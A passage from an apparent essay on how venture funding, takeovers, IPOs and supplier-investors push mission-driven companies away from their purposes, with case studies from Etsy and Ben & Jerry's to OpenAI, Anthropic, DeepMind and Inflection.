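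Another gap is that none of the six companies went public. Clark (2023), in *Money or Mission*, a set of comments on an earlier draft, complained that Aguirre had studied very few companies and had not discussed the social startups that listed successfully. The published article names several, including the egg producer Vital Farms and the insurer Lemonade, but leaves them to future research. Fisch (2023), in *Mission Unaccomplished*, who commented on a draft at the same Oxford conference, was far more enthusiastic and praised the method as novel. The two reactions are compatible. Watching one company for five years is very helpful for learning how the process works, which Aguirre says was her aim, but much less helpful for estimating how often it happens or how large the effect is.

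Another researcher's long stay inside a startup offers some independent support. Wesleyan University's *In a New Book, Alumnus Examines Venture Capital's Impact on Startups* describes a researcher who joined a company he calls AllDone in 2012 and stayed for 19 months. He found that after the company took venture money, it was so intent on growth that it often neglected its lower-level workers, while most of the financial gain went to senior executives and investors. This fits Aguirre's account of where attention goes, but it too covers a single company without comparing it to others.

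### Studies with larger samples

Statistical studies allow the comparison, but with a much cruder measure. They mostly use corporate social responsibility scores, which combine factors such as a company's environmental record and its treatment of staff. Alakent, Goktan and Khoury (2020), in *Is Venture Capital Socially Responsible?*, found that venture-backed companies had worse records than other companies. Their records improved over time, but more slowly than those of the other companies. Records were significantly better where the venture firms had a responsible investment policy and took a broader view of whom a company should serve. This result is more hopeful for impact investors than Aguirre's.

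Venture-backed companies might score lower on social responsibility because venture funds prefer companies that care less about it. To address part of this problem, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *Venture Capital and Corporate Social Responsibility*, followed companies that already had venture investors and found that their scores rose after the investors left. Investors may tend to leave just when a company is settling down and would have improved anyway, so Cheng and colleagues used the age of the fund to predict when it would leave. An old fund has to sell whether or not the company is about to improve. From this analysis, they concluded that the investors' departure probably caused the rise in scores. The method assumes that a fund's age has no other connection with a company's score, which is debatable, since an older fund's companies have usually had longer to mature.

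If Cheng and colleagues are right, the damage is at least partly reversible. Aguirre suspects that early funding has a lasting effect on a company, and the slow improvement that Alakent and colleagues found is consistent with that. But a rise in scores after the investors leave seems to fit temporary investor pressure better. A founder who stays and keeps the mission alive until then may be able to rebuild it.

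The findings are mixed. Drobetz, El Ghoul and colleagues found in 2024 that private equity and venture backing improved the environmental and social performance of small and medium-sized firms, especially those at greater risk of failure. This is roughly what one would expect if lack of money were the main obstacle to social goals, and it is a reason not to generalise from the two 2020 studies. But environmental and social scores are an imperfect test of mission drift, because a company could abandon the poor customers it was founded to serve and still score well on recycling and parental leave.

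Research on PBCs addresses the question more directly, because these companies have written a public purpose into their charters. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) studied all 295 Delaware PBCs that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. Together these companies raised more than $2.5 billion, much of it from ordinary profit-seeking venture firms, in rounds slightly smaller than those of other startups. Consumer PBCs raised more on average than other PBCs, so Dorff and colleagues wondered whether investors valued the public purpose mainly as marketing. They judged that PBC status was secondary for most investors.

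Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, used more data and a comparison group, and found that 11.2 percent of PBCs raised venture capital within three years of being founded, compared with 5.6 percent of other Delaware startups. Part of the gap exists because some companies became PBCs only later, often when they were already raising venture money. Among companies that kept their original legal form, PBCs were still about 50 percent more likely to be funded. The average venture deal was also slightly larger for PBCs, at $20.3 million compared with $18.8 million, and investors' PBC holdings were more likely to reach an IPO than the same investors' other holdings.

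Of the companies that raised venture capital and converted to a PBC, nearly 80 percent converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when the investors could usually have stopped the conversion. Chen and Mezzanotti attribute much of the demand for PBCs to investors who care about social results. After raising a fund with social aims, venture firms were 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year. When states restricted public pension funds from considering such aims, PBCs' share of venture deals in those states fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2 percent.

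So venture investors are generally not hostile to a stated mission. This is evidence against a crude version of the "default container" argument, in which investors see a public purpose as a threat and remove it. It is much weaker evidence against Aguirre's version, since Pantry Mate's investors weren't hostile either. A company can keep its charter, raise its next round and go public while its people stop working on the mission.

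Chen and Mezzanotti found that PBCs file more patents for green technology than other companies, though no more patents overall. This is their one result on what PBCs do, and it leaves open whether PBCs keep their social promises. Testing Aguirre's argument properly would require comparing PBCs with similar purposes and similar amounts of money, some with venture investors and some without, and checking several years later which were still doing what they had promised. Delaware had registered more than 6,000 PBCs by the end of 2024, so there should be enough companies for such a study.

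## What happens to a mission when the company is sold or goes public?

A company that keeps its mission through every funding round can still lose it when it is sold or goes public. After a sale, the buyer chooses the directors. After an IPO, anyone can buy shares, and any shareholder can sell to a bidder with other plans. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, called this loss of social aims "amoral drift" and argued that it can happen even if most of the company's shareholders share those aims.

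### How shareholders sell what they would vote to keep

Suppose Lantern has gone public and has 100 shareholders with one share each. Each share is worth $50. A bidder who cares only about money works out that Lantern would be worth $60 a share if it abandoned the rural clinics. Abandoning them would do $3,000 of harm to patients. The bidder offers $55 for every share and announces that, once it owns more than half of them, it will force out the remaining shareholders at $52 a share.

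Suppose first that the shareholders vote on the plan and one of them has the deciding vote. In Hart and Zingales's model, people count harm to others only if they feel responsible for it, and a shareholder feels responsible for harm in proportion to her holding. She owns 1 percent of Lantern, so her part of the harm is $30. If she cares about that harm as much as about her own money, she weighs $30 against her $5 gain and votes no. She would vote no even if she gave the harm a fifth of that weight, since $6 is still more than $5.

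But each shareholder decides alone whether to sell, without a vote. Her one share has perhaps a 1 percent chance of deciding the outcome, so she now counts the harm as 30 cents. If the bid fails, she gains $5 by selling, because she can buy a share back at $50. If it succeeds, she gets $55 by selling and $52 by waiting, so she gains $3 by selling. She sells in either case, and so does everyone else. The bidder pays $5,500 for a company that will soon be worth $6,000, and the clinics lose their X-ray service even though every shareholder would have voted to keep it.

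Takeovers don't reliably restore a lost mission. A buyer who wanted to restore the clinics would have to pay at least $60 a share for stock that would then be worth $50 a share, losing at least $1,000. Everyone who cares about the clinics would rather someone else paid. Hart and Zingales assume that such a buyer gets no satisfaction from preventing the harm, which is probably too strong, since rich people give large sums to charity. Still, the buyer would lose money on the rescue, while the original bidder makes a profit.

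The example depends on shareholders who wait getting a lower price for their shares, and Hart and Zingales concede that American law has largely ruled out this tactic. Delaware courts have made it difficult, if not impossible, to force out the last shareholders for much less than the others received. Boards can also adopt a "poison pill", which lets the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a bidder's stake passes a set limit. A hostile bidder then usually has to win a shareholder vote first, which gives shareholders a chance to protect the mission. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because boards and fund managers misunderstand their legal duties.

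ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, points out that the result also depends on how shareholders reason about right and wrong. A shareholder who judges an act only by its consequences will sell, because one share makes almost no difference, but a follower of Kant, who asks what would happen if everyone sold, might refuse.

The model fits the sale of a private startup less well. Lantern's investors own 49 percent after the third round, so they know their decision affects the outcome. They may sell anyway, because their fund has a deadline and they are managing other people's money.

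### The duty to get the best price

Directors lose much of their legal freedom to favour a mission once they decide to sell control of the company. In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon was resisting a hostile bidder, and its directors favoured a friendlier buyer who had promised to protect some of the company's lenders. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Revlon Inc v MacAndrews And Forbes Holdings Inc* that directors facing a takeover threat may consider other groups only if stockholders get some related benefit. When a sale becomes inevitable, the court said, directors become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders", a passage that *Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) calls perhaps the most quoted in the decision.

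The duty is narrower than its reputation. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) describes it as a requirement to take reasonable steps toward the best available price. The same court ruled in a 2009 case about the chemical company Lyondell that the duty does not arise merely because a company is "in play", according to Law Journal Newsletters' *DE Supreme Court Reverses In Lyondell* (2009). Lantern's board could therefore turn down an offer and stay independent. But if it chose to sell for cash, and a buyer who would close the clinic service offered $5 a share more than one who would keep it, the board would generally have to take the higher price. (Directors of a PBC have more room to choose the lower bid.)

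The sale of Twitter in 2022 is a well-known example. Twitter described its purpose as serving the public conversation, and no founder held enough votes to block a sale. In April Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share, about $44 billion in all and 38 percent above the share price before he disclosed his stake. The board adopted a poison pill, then agreed to sell ten days later. Technology shares fell, Musk tried to withdraw, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, which he did in October. About a week later, he dismissed roughly half the staff. The board had served its stockholders very well, but once it had decided to sell for cash, it had little legal basis for choosing a lower bidder out of concern that Musk might harm the public conversation.

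Twitter's stockholders voted on the sale, and nearly 99 percent of the votes cast favoured it. This suggests that a vote may not protect a company's social aims. Perhaps few stockholders expected harm (Musk's supporters expected the sale to improve public debate), or perhaps by September the offer was too far above the market price to refuse. Twitter had lost money in 2021 and would probably have cut jobs under any owner, but Musk's purchase added about $13 billion of debt, and the interest made deep cuts more urgent.

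### Pressure after an IPO

A company that lists its shares normally keeps its board and managers, so any drift is likely to be slower than after a sale. American listed companies have long published quarterly results, and their share prices can drop within minutes if profits fall short of forecasts. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 finance executives for a 2005 paper, and about 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and a discount for rural clinics would be just as easy to cut.

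Activist investors buy a small stake in a company, often only a few percent, and campaign for a new strategy, new directors or a sale. Hart and Zingales consider them less dangerous than hostile bidders because an activist needs other shareholders' votes. But investment funds hold most of those votes, and their managers may think they owe their clients the highest return. Some shareholders push the other way, and in *The New Corporate Governance* Hart and Zingales describe a sharp rise in campaigns on environmental and social issues, including some that may lower a company's market value.

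Listed technology companies also pay staff partly in shares. If the share price halves, so does that part of everyone's pay, and the people who can most easily find other work may leave. Being paid in shares gives even employees who joined for the mission a personal reason to want whatever raises the price.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, came under much of this pressure. In 2012 it became a certified B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. It went public in April 2015 at $16 a share. The price reached $30 on the first day and had fallen below $8 by early 2016. In May 2017 Etsy reported a small quarterly loss, and an activist hedge fund called for changes that included a possible sale. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman. By the end of June the company had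 announced it would cut more than a fifth of its staff. Later that year Etsy gave up its B Corp certification, which it could have kept only by becoming a PBC. It raised its commission on sales from 3.5 to 5 percent in 2018 and to 6.5 percent in 2022, when thousands of sellers went on strike.

Etsy's costs had been growing too fast, and a private owner might well have wanted cuts too. But the company was close to breaking even and had more than $200 million in cash and short-term investments, so it could have cut gradually. The listing probably explains why the changes came so quickly, but it doesn't explain all of the drift. Etsy had already loosened its rules in 2013, when it was still private and venture-backed, to let sellers use outside manufacturers. Silverman also kept some social aims. In 2019 Etsy began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries, and sellers' total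 sales grew strongly while he was in charge.

### Two food companies and their buyers

Campbell Soup bought the baby food company Plum Organics for $250 million in 2013, and Plum became a PBC within weeks. Only stockholders can sue to enforce a PBC's purpose, and Campbell owned all the stock, so there was no outside stockholder to object when Plum later dropped its B Corp certification. Poor results may have contributed to that decision, since Campbell sold Plum to Sun-Maid in 2021 for about $100 million. If Plum had stayed independent and struggled, it might also have cut spending on certification and free food, but its founders would have had to make that decision themselves.

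The yogurt company Stonyfield kept its main aim through two changes of owner. Its founders ran an organic farming school in New Hampshire and began selling yogurt in 1983 to support it. They raised money from hundreds of individuals, who eventually wanted to cash out. The French food group Danone bought 40 percent in 2001 and most of the rest over the next few years. Gary Hirshberg stayed as chief executive until 2012. Danone sold Stonyfield to Lactalis, also French, for $875 million in 2017, and the company has remained an organic producer. When a Danone milk brand ended its contracts with 89 organic farms in the north-eastern United States in 2021, Stonyfield offered to take on some of them.

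Stonyfield's mission was easier to keep because the company was growing and because the mission was part of the product. Each sale helped pay for organic milk, customers paid extra for it, and inspectors checked the farms. An owner who switched to ordinary milk would have lost the organic label and probably many of the customers. Plum's products also stayed organic under Campbell, but the giveaways and the certification were easier to drop because fewer customers would notice.

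### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield opened their first ice cream shop in Vermont in 1978. In 1984 they paid for a factory by selling shares only to Vermont residents, which let them avoid venture capital (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). They also set up a foundation that received 7.5 percent of pre-tax profits. But sales growth slowed, and the share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. Cohen and a group of investors bid $38 a share to take the company private. Unilever, the consumer goods group, offered $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Clark, 2000, *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*). The board accepted Unilever's offer in April 2000.

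The board of Ben & Jerry's could probably have refused to sell, because the company was a Vermont company and Vermont law lets directors consider staff, customers and the community. Page and Katz (2012), in *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's*, call it a "popular legend" that the law forced the board to take the higher bid. The board sold, but negotiated for unusual protections, as the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind later did when they sold to Google.

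The merger contract gave Ben & Jerry's its own board, with nine of the eleven directors independent of Unilever. The independent directors chose their own successors, whom Unilever had to elect. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand, while Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations and could replace the chief executive after consulting the board. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing against Unilever and Magnum, the ice cream company that Unilever later spun off. The filing quotes Unilever's former chief counsel as saying, about the arrangement's permanence, that Unilever can't "run out the clock."

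Unilever's arrangement with Ben & Jerry's largely worked for about two decades. In 2008 the chief executive Unilever had appointed wanted to close the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Unilever dropped the plan after the independent directors objected that it would harm the local economy. The board also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted a standard that excluded genetically modified ones. Unilever paid the Ben & Jerry's Foundation more than $68 million over 24 years. The arrangement lasted longer than most venture funds or chief executives do, so it is good evidence that a mission can survive a sale.

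The arrangement with Unilever began to break down in 2021, after Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the brand's rights there without the board's consent, and the directors sued in July 2022. The two sides settled that December, but the directors sued again in November 2024. In its filing, the foundation accuses Unilever of blocking a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and of forcing out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the board. Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever resigned voluntarily.

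In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as Magnum, a separate listed company. About a week later, Ben & Jerry's introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which removed Anuradha Mittal, the chair of the independent board and a director since 2007. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) explained that the limit was retroactive and also applied to two other directors. By late January six of the eight directors were gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever. Investors in an AI company could try to sideline its independent trustees in a similar way.

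Ben & Jerry's presented the new rules as good corporate governance that would protect its historical mission. Magnum has also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Term limits are common, and a long-serving chair can be a problem. But the contract left removals to the independent directors, which gives little protection if an owner can change who is eligible to serve.

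In August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the merger contract did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. That leaves the company to enforce many of the promises, and it is unlikely to sue Magnum, its owner. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and they can sue in their own names over payments they say Unilever missed under the 2022 settlement.

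Ten days later, Ben & Jerry's added three independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). The foundation plans to suspend its work on 31 December because Magnum has cut its funding, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026). Magnum disputes the foundation's account and said in July that it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). The brand still supports refugees in Britain and buys fair trade sugar and chocolate. Its chief executive, Jochanan Senf, said he intends to prove the company can pursue its social mission under Magnum (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its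 cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

Disappointing results contributed to the sale in 2000, and an independent Ben & Jerry's might have had to cut its social spending or accept a worse buyer. But poor results don't explain the later conflict, since the brand has more than $1 billion in revenue and Magnum reports that its sales grew 9 percent in the first nine months of 2026. A better explanation is that the independent directors could take political positions that might hurt Unilever's other brands. The move to a stock market listing then seems to have made the conflict worse. The foundation alleges in its filing that a Unilever executive warned Stever in February 2025 that the board's behaviour would make the planned listing harder, though the quarrel was already years old by then.

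Magnum could also argue that the independent directors had drifted from the mission, since the mission statement in the 2000 articles of incorporation calls it "nonpartisan" and focuses it on children, families and the environment. But the statement also commits the company to seeking nonviolent ways to achieve peace, and the merger contract let the mission evolve and made the board responsible for it. Control over the mission has moved from the independent directors toward the owner, regardless of who is right about Gaza or Trump.

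The founders of Ben & Jerry's now want to buy the company back. In October 2026 they were discussing a deal with Pete Stavros, an executive at the investment firm KKR, that would separate the brand from Magnum and give employees shares, according to KSL's *Ben & Jerry's explores deal with KKR executive*. If Magnum agreed to sell, the founders would probably have to pay full price for a fast-growing brand, and then earn enough to pay for the activism they want to restore.

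## Do AI companies face the same pressures, or different ones?

Lantern's largest funding round raised $75 million, while OpenAI announced a round of $110 billion in February 2026 (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). A leading AI developer's largest cost is compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models. Nearly three-quarters of the $110 billion came from two companies that sell compute. Amazon, which rents out data centres, put in $50 billion, and Nvidia, which designs AI chips, put in $30 billion.

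Unlike a venture fund, Amazon and Nvidia also earn money every year from what OpenAI buys from them, so they can profit from its growth long before they sell their shares.

### Investors that are also suppliers

| Developer | Supplier | Supplier's investment | Compute the developer has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about $13 billion | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $50 billion | $138 billion |
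| Anthropic | Google | $10 billion in 2026, and up to $20 billion more | at least $121.3 billion by 2033 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | $5 billion in 2026, and up to $15 billion more | at least $110 billion by 2036 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | up to $5 billion | at least $44.9 billion by 2033 |

OpenAI has also promised about $300 billion to the cloud company Oracle. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts, puts OpenAI's total at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion. These totals include sums the companies may never have to pay. OpenAI has not published a stock market filing, so outsiders mostly can't tell which of its contracts it could cancel.

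Anthropic's filings are more informative. Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). An amended filing in November raised the Google minimum by almost $7 billion, bringing the total for the three companies to $276 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Other contracts are easier to end. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

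Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimums come to roughly $35 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, the minimums would take up about half of the company's revenue. Meanwhile, many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn, 2026).

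Unlike the pressure from a venture fund, this growth pressure doesn't end with an exit. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until 2036, regardless of who owns the shares. A charity that signed the same contract would need the same revenue, so this part of the pressure comes more from the cost of the technology than from being venture-backed.

Some supplier money does work like venture money. Google can delay part of its further funding if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months, much like the milestones venture investors set between rounds. Anthropic says it has always exceeded these targets, but it blacked them out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to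 $42 billion of the rent as notes, which normally add 9 percent interest a year to the debt. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.5 billion in five years.

Google also competes with Anthropic through its own model, Gemini, and earns a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud service. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) shows that Amazon and Microsoft, like Google, are each a shareholder, supplier, sales channel and rival of Anthropic. Nolan (2026) valued Google's stake of about 14 percent at roughly $135 billion in June, slightly more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Google.

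The suppliers' power has limits. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its IPO, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could miss its growth targets for some time and still pay its bills. Suppliers can also come to depend on their customers. Microsoft would hurt itself badly by cutting off OpenAI, which, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), brought it $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of its revenue.

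AI companies can also delay an exit for longer than a typical venture fund could wait. OpenAI is eleven years old and was still raising money privately in November 2026, reportedly at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), though Anthropic listed within six years. Early investors and staff can cash out by selling their shares to newer investors. This eases the pressure from the fund's deadline, but the newer investors have paid a higher price and need the company to grow further. For someone who bought at $1.25 trillion to triple their money, OpenAI would have to be worth $3.75 trillion.

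### The superstakeholder argument

OpenAI and Anthropic both set out to protect their boards from profit-seeking shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that they should have guarded against "superstakeholders" instead. These are suppliers and employees who own valuable stakes in the company and whom the company can't do without.

The best AI researchers and the largest cloud companies can charge a great deal, so a young company with little cash pays them partly in shares. Employees on a plain salary and suppliers waiting for payment prefer a stable company. Once they own shares, they have the same reason as a venture fund to prefer a riskier plan.

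Superstakeholders can put pressure on a company by threatening to leave, while ordinary shareholders who want more profit have to win a vote or a lawsuit. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote. But when the board dismissed him in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to resign, Microsoft offered them all jobs, and Altman was back within days.

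The staff's threat was credible because AI researchers can easily find new work. The staff also had a lot to lose if Altman didn't return. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier that year, and some outside investors were pulling out of such sales. Microsoft's leverage came from its servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" without them. Microsoft's job offer made it safer for the staff to leave, so each threat strengthened the other.

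Even a board that doesn't care about profit can give in to the threat of losing the company's staff and servers. Without them, the company probably couldn't pursue its mission, and directors may decide that letting it drift from its purpose is better than letting it collapse.

The chapter acknowledges that its account of motives is speculative. OpenAI's staff might have backed Altman out of loyalty, or because the board barely explained itself. Employees with shares also don't always push toward profit. In 2018 thousands of Google employees, many of them paid partly in shares, protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let it lapse. The contract was tiny beside Google's revenue, so the protest cost the employees almost no money. Still, it suggests that employees who are hard to replace can defend a mission as well as undermine one, depending largely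 on what they believe and how much money is at stake.

### What would weaken the superstakeholders

A developer can reduce a supplier's leverage by using several suppliers. OpenAI relied almost entirely on Microsoft in 2023. It has since signed with Oracle and expanded a $38 billion agreement with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. No single supplier could now paralyse either company the way Microsoft could have paralysed OpenAI, though moving a lot of work at short notice would still be hard. But a new supplier may also be a new superstakeholder, since all of OpenAI's suppliers gain if it keeps buying more. Tom's Hardware reported that, under the terms of Nvidia's investment, OpenAI committed to use five gigawatts of computing capacity, which would take about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

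Limits on suppliers' votes offer less protection. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Its contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each can waive its own cap. These terms would prevent Amazon from electing directors, but it could still demand tough terms when a contract came up for renewal.

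The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers giving employees more shares after three years if the company has met its safety goals, and fewer if it has had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it controls everyone's pay. A board that had itself drifted from the mission could set easy goals, so the chapter suggests giving the job to an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. Three years may still be too short, because some dangers could take much longer to appear, but few people would accept a job that paid them in fifteen years.

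A company could also avoid paying in shares by raising cash from people who share its mission. The chapter describes a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. A company that raised $1 billion this way and then abandoned the goals would owe the $1 billion, so its shareholders would have a reason to hold it to them. Another proposal is to issue cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders give up the mission, which would shrink everyone else's stake. Few investors want such bonds, and according to the chapter this is the main obstacle, since a private startup can't sell them to the general public. A listed company can, so Anthropic could now at least try. It could also afford to pay staff more in cash, though people who expect the shares to rise may not want that.

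### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. They took venture money, and in January 2014 they sold the company to Google for a reported £400 million. Google had the computers and could pay researchers far more than a startup. The founders reportedly made the sale conditional on a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an ethics board to oversee that technology. Google never said who sat on the board.

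The founders then spent years trying to get some independence back. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful technology. Google turned them down that spring. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist because it depended financially on Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2019 DeepMind lost about £477 million, all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt to it.

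A smaller promise had already failed. DeepMind had an app that helped British hospitals spot kidney injuries, and in 2016 Suleyman said patients' data would never be linked to Google's accounts or products. Two years later Google announced it would take over the app's team, and DeepMind's panel of independent reviewers was to close. Google said the data would stay under the hospitals' control, but the separation that had reassured people was gone. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory and had the combined group work on Gemini.

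Google could refuse because it owned all the shares, so the superstakeholder argument isn't needed to explain this. Unilever could have refused Ben & Jerry's in much the same way if it hadn't signed a detailed contract. The founders' reason for selling so early was special to AI: they needed money for computers and researchers. The sale also paid for work of great public value. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins free of charge, and it is hard to think of a venture fund that would have paid for that.

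### Inflection

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and co-founded Inflection as a PBC. Its product was Pi, a chatbot meant to be kind and supportive. Inflection raised more than $1.5 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and bought access to one of the world's largest collections of AI chips.

In March 2024 Suleyman and another co-founder, Karén Simonyan, moved to Microsoft to run its consumer AI business, and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models. Investors reportedly got their money back with a modest gain. Inflection continued under a new chief executive, who shifted it to selling AI to businesses.

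Being a PBC might have helped Inflection's directors turn down a buyer, but nobody bought the company. Its ownership, charter and stated purpose stayed the same, while the people who could carry out that purpose left, as employees are free to do. The directors would have had to approve the licence, but refusing would probably have left the company with no money from Microsoft and hardly any staff. Britain's competition regulator treated the deal as a merger despite its legal form, and cleared it that September. Its review concerned competition, so it had no reason to consider what happened to Inflection's mission.

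Inflection is the clearest case of superstakeholders getting around a company's legal form, because Microsoft was an investor and the staff were the main asset. Greed may not have had much to do with it. Pi had about a million daily users and no obvious way to earn back $1.5 billion, while OpenAI and Google were spending far more on their own chatbots. A nonprofit in the same position might also have lost its staff.

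### Is competition the real cause?

If so, changing the legal form of AI companies would achieve little. A developer that tests its models for six extra months, or turns down a large contract, may lose its customers and researchers to a competitor that does neither.

Google's rules on weapons are good evidence for this. After staff protests in 2018, Google published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Hassabis had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind. In a blog post explaining the change, he and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead it.

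Google's corporate form was the same in 2025 as in 2018. It had been a listed company since 2004, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still held just over half of the votes, so no activist investor could have forced the change. Other developers with different structures moved the same way. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, when a nonprofit still controlled it, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November. The form of ownership probably doesn't explain the change, since companies with three different forms all made it in just over a year.

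But they had more in common than competition between developers. Russia had invaded Ukraine, Western governments were spending more on military technology, and many people in the industry had changed their minds about working with them. By the earlier test for telling drift from a change of plan, someone who cared only about Google's original principles might have approved some of this work. But they would probably have kept a narrower ban, whereas Google replaced its list of forbidden uses with general commitments to human oversight and international law.

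Competition doesn't determine everything a company does, either. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Both companies were PBCs by then and faced the same rivals, so neither PBC status nor competition explains why only Anthropic ended up in that dispute. Their leaders' judgement seems to have mattered, as did who had the power to overrule them.

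Anthropic gives competition more weight on the larger question of whether to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes from its filing that the company won't slow its research unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to hand much of that research over to AI. Lawyers write such filings to warn investors of everything that could go wrong, so the filing may overstate the danger from rivals. Still, a company with an unusually strong public purpose is telling investors that it would be too risky to act on part of that purpose unless its rivals did the same.

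Corporate form and competition are also partly the same problem. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame an economy organised around growth, in which competition, profit and speed work against safety, and they want to reform businesses as well as the wider system. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has $248 billion of supply contracts with the two companies. An investor with shares in two rivals might normally want them to compete less, but one that also sells them computers benefits if both keep buying more to stay ahead of each other. So the way these companies raise money may be speeding up the race, even if each of them sees the race as outside its control.

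To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which one pressure changed and the other stayed roughly the same. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and Anthropic's listing in November 2026 each changed one company's form while its rivals stayed in place. If Anthropic starts spending less time testing its models, or accepts contracts it used to refuse, and its unlisted competitors don't, its new shareholders would be a likely cause. If all of them change together, competition would be the better explanation. An enforced industry-wide slowdown would be a better test because it would remove much of the fear of falling behind. If a company kept cutting its safety work under those conditions, competition would be an unlikely explanation.

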